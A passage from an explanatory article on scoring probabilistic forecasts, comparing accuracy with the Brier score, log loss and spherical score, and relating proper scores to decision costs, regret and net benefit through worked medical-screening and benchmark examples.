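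The split is exact when each group contains a single forecast value. Real models rarely repeat a value, so analysts usually bin similar forecasts. Each bin needs enough cases. If every case had its own bin, each observed frequency would be 0 or 1, so resolution would look perfect and the whole Brier score would count as calibration error.

### The same split for other scores

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives the same three terms for proper scores in general. Under log loss, uncertainty in the example is 0.533, A gains 0.097 from resolution, and C loses 0.511 to miscalibration. C's loss is about five times A's gain, compared with one and a half times under the Brier score, because log loss so heavily penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong.

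Accuracy is also proper at a threshold of one half, so we can try to split the error rate in the same way. Uncertainty is 0.225, the error rate of someone who always predicts a relapse. Telling the two groups apart doesn't change the error rate, because the groups' rates of 0.40 and 0.05 average to 0.225. Reporting 0.99 instead of 0.775 doesn't change it either. Resolution and calibration error are therefore both zero for all four forecasters.

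A strictly proper score always rewards resolution, but accuracy rewards it only when the forecasts place cases on opposite sides of one half. If the first group's true risk had been 0.35 instead of 0.60, a constant forecast would have been right 65% of the time and A 80%.

### A measured case

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) includes a real example of two forecasters with the same accuracy. The researchers used a neural network that estimates the probability that a white blood cell is a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. It classified roughly 94% of 300 images correctly, but its probabilities were too cautious for its accuracy. The researchers recalibrated the probabilities without changing any label, so accuracy stayed the same while calibration error fell from 0.036 to 0.005.

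Three hundred novices then judged images before and after seeing the network's output. One hundred saw the cautious probabilities, one hundred the recalibrated ones, and one hundred only labels. Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points in the three groups, with no evidence of a difference between them. Calibration error fell only in the group that saw the cautious probabilities, from 0.063 to 0.041. Someone who measured only accuracy would have concluded that people learned equally well from all three displays.

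At the start, the people in that group classified about 70% of the images correctly, but their resolution was 0.058, slightly less than their calibration error. Half the cells were blasts, so uncertainty was 0.25 and their average Brier score was about 0.255. They would have scored about as well by answering "50%" to every image. They could tell the cells apart to some extent, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit.

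### Probabilities below the top class

With more than two classes, accuracy also discards how the remaining probability is spread. Take a patient whose true probabilities for three diagnoses are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each of these reports names the first diagnosis and is right half the time:

| Report | Expected accuracy | Expected Brier score (multi-class) | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.620 | 1.030 |
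| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.5 | 0.663 | 1.094 |
| (0.5, 0.05, 0.45) | 0.5 | 0.745 | 1.405 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1.000 | infinite |

A doctor who believed the last report would order no further tests and miss another disease in half of such patients. One who believed (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) would have almost no reason to test for one disease before another.

The error in the report (0.5, 0.05, 0.45) is harder to detect. Its top probability is correct, so it passes a test of confidence calibration, which doesn't check the probabilities of the other diagnoses. But it gives the third diagnosis nine times the probability of the second, when the second is likelier. Combining accuracy with that test still doesn't detect this error.

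Reporting every probability can be impractical when there are thousands of classes. Resin (2023), in *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, proposes a compromise in which the forecaster lists only the most likely classes with their probabilities, and the scorer divides the leftover probability equally among the rest. For the patient above, listing only the first diagnosis at 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which has an expected Brier score of 0.625. The full forecast scores 0.620, and a bare label, treated as (1, 0, 0), scores 1.000. Adding one honest probability to the label therefore closes nearly all of the gap between the label and the full forecast. It closes less of the gap when the unlisted classes have very unequal probabilities.

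### Near misses and confident errors

Accuracy also treats all wrong answers alike. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026), a paper on models that learn new tasks one after another, compares two forecasts for a case whose true class is the first of four. One model outputs (0.48, 0.49, 0.02, 0.01) and the other (0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.15). Both get the case wrong, but their log losses are 0.73 and 3.00, and their multi-class Brier scores are 0.51 and 1.43.

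The paper is about how much a model forgets of its earlier tasks. Judged by accuracy, both models appear to have forgotten the class completely, although the first model would get the case right if 0.01 of probability moved from the second class to the first. A single case can't show which model forecasts better in general, but the average Brier score and log loss over many cases distinguish a model that often comes close from one that is often confidently wrong.

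### The jump at one half

Although large changes in a forecast can leave accuracy unchanged, tiny ones can change it sharply. Suppose a model gives 200 of its 1,000 cases a probability of 0.499, and the event happens in 120 of them. All 200 get the label "no event", which is right 80 times. If the probability rises to 0.501, the label becomes "event", which is right 120 times, so accuracy jumps by 4 percentage points. The Brier score improves by only 0.00008. If the probability then rises from 0.501 to the correct value of 0.6, the Brier score improves by 0.002 and accuracy doesn't change.

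The 4-point jump in accuracy matters if someone acts at a threshold of 50%, because 40 more decisions then turn out right. If people act at 10%, or if users have different thresholds, moving a forecast from 0.499 to 0.501 has hardly any practical effect, and the jump reflects only where the evaluator put the cut-off.

### The statistical price

Accuracy on $n$ test cases can take only $n+1$ values, so with 20 cases it moves in steps of 5 percentage points. Improving the probabilities without changing any predicted label does not change accuracy. On a large test set the steps are tiny, but accuracy is still a noisy way to compare two models.

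*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a simple way to calculate the noise. For each test case, subtract the old model's result from the new one's, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The difference is 1, 0 or −1. If the models are equally accurate in truth, the variance of this difference is the share of cases that exactly one of them gets right. Call that share $d$. For independent cases, the standard error of the measured gap in accuracy is then

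$$\sqrt{d/n}.$$

With $d$ = 10% and 1,000 cases, the standard error is one percentage point. A model whose true accuracy is half a point higher than another's would score lower about three times in ten. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of a point would take 16,000 cases.

For A and B, $d$ is zero and they always tie on accuracy, but the Brier score separates them with relatively few cases. On 200 cases drawn from the two groups, the expected gap in Brier score is 0.031, with a standard error of about 0.009.

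*Signal and Noise* (2025) measured a similar effect in language-model testing. The researchers replaced right-or-wrong scores with bits-per-byte, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares differences between models with random fluctuation during training, rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP (programming problems). On 90% of the benchmarks, the new score also made experiments on small models better at predicting which larger model would perform best.

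These gains show that right-or-wrong scoring discards information useful for choosing between models, but not that bits-per-byte measures the same ability. A model can give a high probability to the reference solution without being able to produce a working one, so a developer who cares about working programs still has to run the ones the model writes.

### How accuracy can favour the wrong model

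Harrell's simulated example, in which the most accurate of four models was one that ignored a strong predictor, combines several of these problems. He gives the full results for the 400 people, 57% of whom had the disease, in *Information Allergy* (2010), a set of conference slides:

| Predictors | C-index | Likelihood-ratio chi-square | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.592 | 10.5 | 62.2% |
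| Sex | 0.589 | 12.4 | 58.8% |
| Age and sex | 0.639 | 22.8 | 60.0% |
| None | 0.500 | 0.0 | 57.3% |

The C-index is the chance that a random person with the disease gets a higher predicted risk than a random person without it. The chi-square measures how much better a model fits than one with no predictors. Dividing it by twice the number of people gives the reduction in average log loss, which is 0.013 for age alone and 0.029 for age and sex together.

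Adding any predictor slightly improves a model's fit to its training data. But adding sex to age raises the chi-square by 12.3, and an irrelevant predictor would raise it that much only about once in 2,000 tries ($P$ = 0.0005). By both of these measures, the model should include sex. Yet accuracy falls from 62.2% to 60.0%, because the model classifies nine fewer people correctly.

Harrell's *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* includes the simulation's formula, which shows why accuracy gives so little credit for sex. The log odds of disease are 0.04 × (age − 50), plus 0.75 for men. At age 60, the true risk is therefore 60% for women and 76% for men. Both are above one half, so a model that uses sex gives better probabilities but the same labels. Men's risk passes one half at about age 31 and women's at 50, so knowing someone's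 sex affects the best label only between those ages.

Chance could easily account for the rest. For example, if the models with and without sex as a predictor gave different labels to 60 of the 400 people, the standard error of the difference in correct labels would be about eight, so it would not be unusual for the better model to get nine fewer right.

Harrell also cites two analyses of seven published studies that tried to predict cancer outcomes from gene activity. One measured the percentage classified correctly on a single split of the data and found no signal in five studies. The other used the C-index with repeated cross-validation, which tests a model on many splits, and found a signal in six. The second analysis also corrected the statistical tests, so the choice of score may explain only part of the difference in results.

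### What accuracy keeps

Accuracy does measure whether a classifier identified the most probable class. In Resin's terms, it elicits the *mode*, meaning a forecaster who must name one class maximizes expected accuracy by naming the most probable one. Accuracy is the right measure when users need only a name, as with the flowers, and every wrong name is equally bad.

Accuracy can distinguish between classifiers that tie on the Brier score. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* describes two calibrated classifiers for an event that happens half the time. The first reports 0 for a sixth of cases, 1 for another sixth and 0.5 for the rest. The second reports 0.21 for half the cases and 0.79 for the other half. Both have a resolution of 0.083 and a Brier score of 0.167, but the first has an accuracy of 67% and the second 79%.

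The second classifier, which has the higher accuracy, is better for someone who acts when the probability is above one half. But suppose acting gains 0.75 when the event happens and loses 0.25 when it doesn't, which makes acting worthwhile at any probability above 25%. The first classifier is then worth 0.292 per case and the second only 0.269.

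## Setting the cost of each error before choosing a metric

Accuracy counts a false alarm and a miss equally. For most people who act on a forecast, one of these errors is much worse than the other, and the probability at which they should act depends on how much worse it is. An evaluator who knows how bad each error is can therefore work out how people will use the probabilities and choose a metric that fits that use.

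### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a fruit grower can cover an orchard against frost for $1,000, and would lose a $20,000 crop if frost hit uncovered trees. Not covering costs, on average, $20,000 times the chance of frost, so covering is cheaper whenever that chance is above 5%. Flores and colleagues trace this model to a 1922 paper by Angstrom on weather warnings.

Even a grower with perfect foresight would pay $1,000 before every frost. Compared with that grower, a false alarm wastes $1,000 and a miss wastes $19,000, which is the lost crop minus the price of the cover. The *cost ratio* is the cost of a false alarm divided by the summed costs of a false alarm and a miss:

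$$c = \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000 + 19{,}000} = 0.05.$$

If that sum is the unit of cost, a false alarm costs $c$ and a miss costs $1-c$. For someone who believes that the event has probability $p$, acting has an expected cost of $c(1-p)$ and not acting has an expected cost of $(1-c)p$. The difference is

$$c(1-p) - (1-c)p = c - p,$$

so acting is better whenever $p$ is above $c$. The best decision threshold for honest probabilities is the cost ratio itself.

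Right decisions can have costs too, such as the side effects of a treatment that the patient needed. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, give the general formula, which subtracts from each error the cost of the right decision in the same case:

$$c = \frac{C_{FP}-C_{TN}}{(C_{FP}-C_{TN})+(C_{FN}-C_{TP})}.$$

Here $C_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $C_{FN}$ is the cost of a miss, $C_{TN}$ is the cost of correctly doing nothing, and $C_{TP}$ is the cost of correctly acting.

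Doctors who can't quantify the harm of a missed cancer can often say at what risk they would treat. That threshold implies how much worse they consider a miss than an unnecessary treatment. At a threshold of 5%, a miss is 19 times as bad. This ratio can differ between patients. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, successful cancer surgery gains more years for younger patients, so the threshold might be 10% for them and 20% for older patients. At a risk of 15%, a younger patient would then have surgery and an older one would receive conservative treatment.

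### Regret, and when accuracy is the right measure

*Regret* is the average cost of a classifier's decisions compared with perfect ones. If a share $F$ of all cases are false alarms and a share $M$ are misses, then

$$R(c) = cF + (1-c)M.$$

When the two errors cost the same, $c$ is one half and regret is $(F+M)/2$, or half the error rate. Therefore

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - 2R(\tfrac12).$$

Accuracy is the right measure when people use only the labels, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the threshold is fixed. A program that sorts holiday photos into cats and dogs meets all three conditions.

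*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) proves a result that makes accuracy somewhat more widely useful. Suppose the users of a device have many different cost ratios but can't change its threshold. $F$ and $M$ are then fixed, so regret is linear in $c$. If every cost ratio is equally common, average regret equals the regret at $c = 1/2$, which is again half the error rate. But this assumes that as many users consider false alarms worse as consider misses worse, which is rarely true in medicine or fraud detection.

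Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*, describe a fraud detector that catches 99% of fraudulent transactions and clears 99% of legitimate ones. If 1 transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate, which they say "could be disastrously poor". Whether that is too many depends on the cost of each error. A flagged transaction has a 9% chance of being fraudulent, so checking it is worthwhile if a missed fraud costs more than about ten times as much as a needless check. The detector's 99% accuracy doesn't help to decide this, and a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

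### A screening example

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people for a disease. The true risk is 2% for 900 of them and 30% for the other 100, so 18 people in the larger group and 30 in the smaller one have the disease. The cost ratio for a follow-up examination is 0.05, and the clinic examines everyone whose reported risk is above 5%. Here are three models it might use:

| Reported risk | Accuracy | False alarms | Misses | Cost per 1,000 people |
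|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 30% (honest) | 95.2% | 70 | 18 | 20.6 |
| 1% for everyone | 95.2% | 0 | 48 | 45.6 |
| 6% or 30% | 95.2% | 952 | 0 | 47.6 |

The honest model gives 70 false alarms at a cost of 0.05 each and misses 18 cases at 0.95 each, so its total cost is 70 × 0.05 + 18 × 0.95 = 20.6. This equals the cost of 412 needless examinations, compared with 912 for the second model and 952 for the third. All three models have the same top-1 accuracy because their top-1 label is "no disease" for everyone, which is right for 952 people.

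The third model's only fault is that it reports 6% instead of 2% for the low-risk group. This error more than doubles the cost because it raises the group's reported risk above the threshold. If the clinic knew about the error, it could recalibrate the model or examine only people with a reported risk above 10%, and the cost would fall to 20.6. Neither change would fix the second model, which has no resolution.

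As in the ovarian-tumour example, counting correct decisions at the clinic's own threshold would favour the wrong model. The model that detects no cases would score 95.2%, compared with 91.2% for the calibrated model.

However, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a model supports the best decisions at a threshold as long as it puts cases on the right side of it, so a clinic with one fixed threshold doesn't need good probabilities everywhere. A model that reported 0% for the low-risk group and 100% for the high-risk group would also cost this clinic 20.6. If another clinic used those 0% and 100% forecasts for a riskier procedure, with a cost ratio of 0.4, it would operate on all 100 people in the high-risk group at a cost of 38.8. With the original probabilities, it would operate on nobody, at a cost of 28.8.

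### Every proper score is a mixture of cost ratios

When the cost ratio is unknown or differs between users, an evaluator can average regret over many cost ratios. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, for yes-or-no events, every proper scoring rule amounts to such an average, apart from a constant and some technical conditions. Let $\ell_c(q,y)$ be the cost of acting on report $q$ at cost ratio $c$ when the outcome is $y$. It is $c$ for a false alarm, $1-c$ for a miss and 0 otherwise. A proper loss then has the form

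$$\ell(q,y) = \int_0^1 \ell_c(q,y)\,w(c)\,dc,$$

where the weight $w(c)$ is never negative and says how much each cost ratio matters. Gneiting and Raftery state the condition for strict propriety: every interval of cost ratios, however short, must get some weight.

To see why, take a forecaster who believes $p$ but reports a higher number $q$. A user whose cost ratio is below $p$ acts on either number, and one whose cost ratio is above $q$ acts on neither. Only users with cost ratios between $p$ and $q$ make a different decision. They act when they shouldn't, and each loses $c-p$ on average, as the subtraction above showed. The total loss from misreporting is therefore

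$$\int_p^q (c-p)\,w(c)\,dc.$$

The same argument applies to reports below $p$, with $p-c$ in place of $c-p$. The loss is never negative, so any such mixture is proper. If the mixture puts no weight on some interval of cost ratios, a forecaster whose belief lies inside that interval can report any other number in it at no loss, so the rule isn't strictly proper.

The three scores used so far differ only in their weights:

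| Score | Weight on cost ratio $c$ | Expected loss from reporting $q$ instead of $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | All at $c = 1/2$ | $\lvert 2p-1\rvert$ if one half lies between $p$ and $q$, otherwise 0 |
| Brier score | 2 everywhere | $(q-p)^2$ |
| Log loss | $1/(c(1-c))$ | $p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ |

Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.99 lead to different decisions only for users with cost ratios between those two numbers. Accuracy gives weight only to a cost ratio of one half, so it scores the two forecasts the same.

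Log loss gives more weight to extreme cost ratios. The weight is 4 at a cost ratio of 0.5, 21 at 0.05 and 101 at 0.01. This spreads the weight evenly over the log odds of the cost ratio, so users for whom a miss is 10 to 100 times as bad as a false alarm count as much as those for whom it is 100 to 1,000 times as bad. That suits a forecaster of rare disasters, but *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* calls the range too broad to be useful for clinical work.

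### The factor of two in the Brier score

The Brier score's weight of 2 follows from a short calculation. Spread the cost ratios evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose the event happens after a report of $q$. Users with cost ratios above $q$ didn't act, and each of them pays $1-c$. If the event doesn't happen, users with cost ratios below $q$ acted needlessly, and each of them pays $c$. The average costs in the two cases are

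$$\int_q^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-q)^2}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^q c\,dc = \frac{q^2}{2}.$$

Both are half the squared error, so

$$\text{Brier score} = 2\int_0^1 R(c)\,dc.$$

With these costs, the Brier score is twice the average regret. Flores and colleagues state in Theorem 2.4 that the two are equal, but the proof in their appendix ends with the factor of two. Other papers avoid this factor by changing the units. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues make the two error costs add up to 2 instead of 1, and Zhu and colleagues define the Brier score as half the mean squared error.

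The factor never changes which model wins, but it matters to anyone who wants to turn a Brier score into a cost. Here are the screening models again, with regret per 1,000 people:

| Reported risk | $c=0.05$ | $c=0.10$ | $c=0.20$ | $c=0.50$ | Average over all $c$ | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 30% (honest) | 20.6 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 24.0 | 19.3 | 0.0386 |
| 1% for everyone | 45.6 | 43.2 | 38.4 | 24.0 | 23.6 | 0.0471 |
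| 6% or 30% | 47.6 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 24.0 | 20.0 | 0.0401 |

No model beats the honest one at any cost ratio. The third model's Brier score is only slightly worse, because reporting 6% instead of 2% affects only users whose cost ratios fall between those two numbers. The clinic in the example is one of those users, and the third model costs it more than any other.

These averages assume that users set their thresholds as if the stated probabilities were correct. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show how much this matters by comparing two models on the same data. Model A ranks cases better, with a C-index of 0.79 against 0.67 for model B, but its probabilities are worse, with a Brier score of 0.33 against 0.24. In their units, and with all cost ratios equally likely, users who act on the stated probabilities lose 0.33 with A and 0.23 with B. Users who rely only on the ranking, and act on a larger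 share of cases when false alarms cost less, lose 0.19 with A and 0.25 with B. Choosing by Brier score therefore gives the better model for users who act on the stated probabilities, but can give the worse one for users who plan to adjust them.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers often evaluate a model at one threshold at a time. Their usual measure is *net benefit*, which counts true positives, meaning people with the disease whom the model correctly flags, and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. At a threshold $t$,

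$$\text{net benefit} = T - \frac{t}{1-t}F,$$

where $T$ and $F$ are true positives and false alarms as shares of everyone tested. At a threshold of 5% the penalty is 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel out one true positive.

For the honest screening model, net benefit at 5% is 0.030 − 0.070/19 = 0.026, equivalent to finding 26 cases per 1,000 people with no false alarms. The model that reports 1% for everyone has a net benefit of zero, and the one that reports 6% or 30% has a net benefit of −0.002.

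Net benefit must rank the models in the same order as regret, because the two are linked by

$$\text{net benefit} = \pi - \frac{R(c)}{1-c},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of people who have the disease and the threshold equals $c$. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, prove an equivalent formula and conclude that the choice between the two measures makes no difference at a single threshold.

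A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold. It usually includes two reference lines. The line for treating nobody stays at zero, and the line for treating everybody starts at $\pi$ and falls below zero once the threshold passes $\pi$. A model is worth using only at thresholds where its curve is above both lines. In the screening example, the model that reports 6% or 30% leads the clinic to examine everyone at any threshold below 6%, so its curve matches the line for treating everybody in that range.

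Millard and colleagues suggest adding a third line showing the highest net benefit the model could reach through recalibration. For the model that reports 6% or 30%, this line would be at 0.026 for a 5% threshold, well above the model's own curve. An evaluator who saw the gap would know to try recalibrating the model before discarding it.

### The objection to the Brier score

In the screening example, the Brier score ranked two flawed models in the wrong order for a particular clinic. Hoessly gives a simpler case. A patient's true risk is 10%, and one model predicts 0% while another predicts 25%. The expected Brier score is 0.100 for the first model and 0.1125 for the second, so the model that rules out the disease scores better. But a doctor with a cost ratio of 0.05 who believed that model would leave the patient untreated, at an expected cost of 0.095. If the doctor believed the other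 model, they would treat the patient, at an expected cost of 0.045.

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that this happens in ordinary clinical situations. Their main example is a surgeon deciding whether to remove lymph nodes to which a cancer may have spread. Removal is fairly harmless, but missing the spread means that the cancer returns. The cancer has spread in 20% of patients. A "sensitive" test detects 95% of these cases but also gives a positive result for half of the other patients. A "specific" test detects only half of the cases but gives a false alarm for just 5% of the others. The paper compares these tests with simple strategies and with prediction models:

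| Strategy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.000 |
| Treat nobody | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Calibrated model | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| Model that overestimates risk | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
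| Model that underestimates risk | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |

At a threshold of 5%, the surgeon should prefer the sensitive test, but its Brier score is worse, at nearly three times that of the specific test. Treating everyone also has a worse Brier score than treating nobody. The model that overestimates risk scores worse than the one that underestimates it, although underestimation is more dangerous here.

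Part of the gap between the tests comes from treating a positive result as a forecast of 100% and a negative result as 0%. The Brier score of such forecasts is just the error rate, so these figures count equally against accuracy, which is 86% for the specific test and 59% for the sensitive one. Assel and colleagues therefore also scored forecasts that gave the actual chance of disease after each result. That chance is 71% after a positive result and 12% after a negative one for the specific test, and 32% and 2% for the sensitive test. The gap shrinks, but the specific test still scores better, at 0.117 against 0.139 (lower is better).

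Schervish's weights explain why. With these probabilities, the sensitive test leads to better decisions at thresholds between about 2% and 20%, and the specific test does so between 20% and 71%. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so the specific test scores better because its range is wider. But a surgeon who would operate at a 5% risk would make better decisions with the sensitive test.

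The conflict can arise only when each option is better at some thresholds, because a model with lower regret at every cost ratio also has the better Brier score. In the table, the calibrated model beats both miscalibrated ones at all three thresholds and on the Brier score. Assel and colleagues say they have used Brier scores themselves in the early stages of developing models. They object only to using them to decide whether a clinic should adopt a test or which of two tests it should choose.

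### Averaging over plausible cost ratios

Net benefit at a single threshold is enough when everyone agrees on the threshold. When they don't, Flores and colleagues propose averaging regret over only the plausible cost ratios. They accept that the full range is too wide, but would narrow it rather than give up on averaging.

The calculation is simple. Choose the lowest and highest plausible cost ratios, $a$ and $b$. Raise every report below $a$ to $a$, lower every report above $b$ to $b$, and call the result $\tilde q$. Do the same to the outcome, so that $\tilde y$ is $b$ if the event happened and $a$ if it didn't. Average regret over the range is then the average over all cases of

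$$\frac{(y-\tilde q)^2 - (y-\tilde y)^2}{2(b-a)}.$$

The 2 is the same factor as before, and again the printed theorem omits it.

For thresholds from 5% to 20%, average regret in the surgeon's example is 0.059 for the sensitive test and 0.093 for the specific one, so the range-limited score correctly ranks the sensitive test higher. Flores and colleagues report 0.12 and 0.18, about twice as large. They find that the range-limited score ranks the options in almost the same order as net benefit at 5%. The exception is treating everyone, which does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%.

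One row of their comparison looks wrong. The model labelled "well calibrated" has a Brier score of 0.17, although Assel and colleagues calculated 0.139, and it scores worse than the model that underestimates risk. On a proper score, a calibrated model can do worse than a miscalibrated version of itself only by chance, and that chance is negligible with a million simulated patients. The result for the two tests doesn't depend on this row.

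#### The breast-cancer case

Flores and colleagues also apply the method to a decision on which guidelines disagree. Doctors can offer the drug tamoxifen to women at raised risk of breast cancer, but the recommended risk threshold has been 1.66%, 2% or 3%, depending on the source. The researchers compared four models on a large public data set. Two came from an earlier study, one with breast density as a predictor and one without. The other two used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the researchers modified one of them to use a 2% threshold during training.

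| Model | C-index | Brier score | Log loss | Range-limited Brier score, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without breast density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 |
| With breast density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost, modified for 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 |

The modified model is clearly the worst on the ordinary Brier score and log loss, but it is the best within the range where doctors disagree, with a score about 18% lower than the others. A range-limited version of log loss gives the same ranking. The range-limited figures are tiny, apparently because they are totals over a range only 1.34 percentage points wide. Averaged over that range, they correspond to a regret of about 25 per 1,000 women for the first three models and 20 for the modified one.

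This is good evidence that the choice of range can reverse a ranking, and the researchers report that the result holds under moderate changes to the limits. It is weaker evidence that doctors should use the modified model. The table doesn't include treating every woman or treating none, so it doesn't show whether any of the four models beats those strategies. Because of the modified model's high Brier score, a doctor also shouldn't quote its probabilities to a patient.

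#### Choosing the range and the units

The range of cost ratios can decide which model ranks first. In the screening example, the model that reports 1% for everyone has an average regret of 45.6 per 1,000 people over cost ratios from 4% to 6%, and the model that reports 6% or 30% has 47.6. From 3% to 10%, the figures are 44.9 and 31.0, so the order reverses. An evaluator should therefore choose the range before seeing the results.

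Averaging across users also requires deciding how much weight each one gets. Suppose one patient has a threshold of 5% and another has a threshold of 20%. In this section's units, the costs of a false alarm and a miss add up to 1 for each patient. Net benefit instead sets the cost of a miss at 1, so a false alarm costs about 0.05 for the first patient and 0.25 for the second. Each patient's threshold is the same in both systems, but averaging net benefit gives the second patient about 19% more weight relative to the first than averaging in this section's units does.

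Millard and colleagues argue that neither system is right in general and that the choice should depend on the clinical situation. In prostate screening, for example, older men lose fewer years of life if a doctor misses a cancer, and they suffer more complications from a biopsy. The cost of a miss therefore falls with age while the cost of a false alarm rises. This is closer to a constant sum than to a constant cost of a miss, though the two changes may not cancel exactly. Flores and colleagues prefer the constant sum because patients who agree on the value of survival can still disagree about side effects. For tamoxifen the dispute hardly matters, because the relative weights differ by less than 2% between thresholds of 1.66% and 3%, whereas they would differ almost fivefold between 5% and 80%.

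#### Flat outside the range

Range-limited scores give no weight to cost ratios outside the range, so by Schervish's condition they are proper but not strictly proper. With a range of 4% to 6%, a forecaster in the screening example gets the same score for reporting 0% instead of an honest 2%, and 100% instead of an honest 30%. When the forecaster's belief is inside the range, such as 5%, any other report has a worse expected score.

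A flat region is harmless if nobody will ever act at the thresholds inside it. It becomes a problem when someone uses the probabilities for another purpose, such as telling a patient how worried to be, or when a new treatment changes the threshold.

Zhu and colleagues avoid flat regions by concentrating the weight on plausible cost ratios while keeping some everywhere else. One of their suggested weightings, a Beta(2, 8) distribution, peaks where a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm. It puts only about 2% of its weight on cost ratios above one half, where the ordinary Brier score puts 50%. Because every interval still gets some weight, the score stays strictly proper. Flores and colleagues object that doctors find it much easier to name the lowest and highest plausible thresholds than to say how spread out such a distribution should be. An evaluator who agrees can still restore strict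 propriety by adding a small multiple of the ordinary Brier score to the range-limited one.

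## Choosing a score that rewards honest probabilities

Range-limited scores suit an evaluator who knows roughly how people will use the probabilities. When the uses are unknown or vary widely, a strictly proper score is safer. The usual choices are log loss, the Brier score and the spherical score, which penalise mistakes differently.

### Log loss, the Brier score and the spherical score

The spherical score divides the probability of the class that occurred by the length of the whole list of probabilities, treated as a vector:

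$$\frac{q_y}{\sqrt{\sum_k q_k^2}}.$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table below shows one minus the score, so that lower is better in every column. It gives the loss when a forecast event fails to happen:

| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss | One minus spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
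| 0.999 | 1.00 | 6.91 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | infinite | 1.00 |

Raising the probability given to a wrong outcome from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log loss and less than 0.02 to either of the other two scores. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, defends the infinite log loss for a forecast that is certain and wrong, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome has nothing left to bet. His university department switched its football forecasting tournament to the log score after 2014, and some players who forecast an outcome with certainty towards the end finished with a score of minus infinity.

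An infinite average is less useful to someone comparing software. A common fix is to replace zeros with a tiny number, but the choice of number affects the result. One wrong forecast made with certainty among 1,000 cases adds 0.035 to the average log loss if the replacement is $10^{-15}$, and 0.007 if it is 0.001. It is better to set a minimum probability as part of the model, before the test.

MacKay also compares the penalties for small errors. If the true probability is $p$ and the report is off by a small amount $e$, the expected loss is about $e^2/2$ multiplied by the score's weight at a cost ratio of $p$ in Schervish's result. For the spherical score, this weight is

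$$\frac{1}{(p^2+(1-p)^2)^{3/2}}.$$

For an honest forecast, the second derivative of the expected spherical score is 2.8 at a probability of 0.5 and falls to about 1 near 0 and 1. The spherical score is therefore most sensitive to small forecast errors near 0.5, where log loss is least sensitive. MacKay suggests using it for finely balanced events, such as tosses of slightly biased coins.

The choice of score can decide which of two imperfect models ranks higher. If the true chance is 0.7, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally far off, and both have an expected Brier score of 0.25. Log loss, where lower is better, favours 0.5 (0.69 against 0.76). The spherical score, where higher is better, favours 0.9 (0.73 against 0.71). *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves the log-loss result in general. If two reports miss the true chance by the same amount in opposite directions, the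 one closer to 0.5 has the lower expected log loss. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) points out that more data doesn't settle such disagreements. As with the range of cost ratios, an evaluator should choose the score before seeing the results.

With three or more classes, the scores also differ in whether they depend on the probabilities given to the wrong classes. MacKay imagines a match in which Brazil beats Ghana. Beforehand, one person had given Brazil a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing, and another had said 55%, 45% and 0%.

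| Forecast | Brier score (multi-class) | Log loss | Spherical score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 | 0.380 | 0.693 | 0.811 |
| 55/45/0 | 0.405 | 0.598 | 0.774 |

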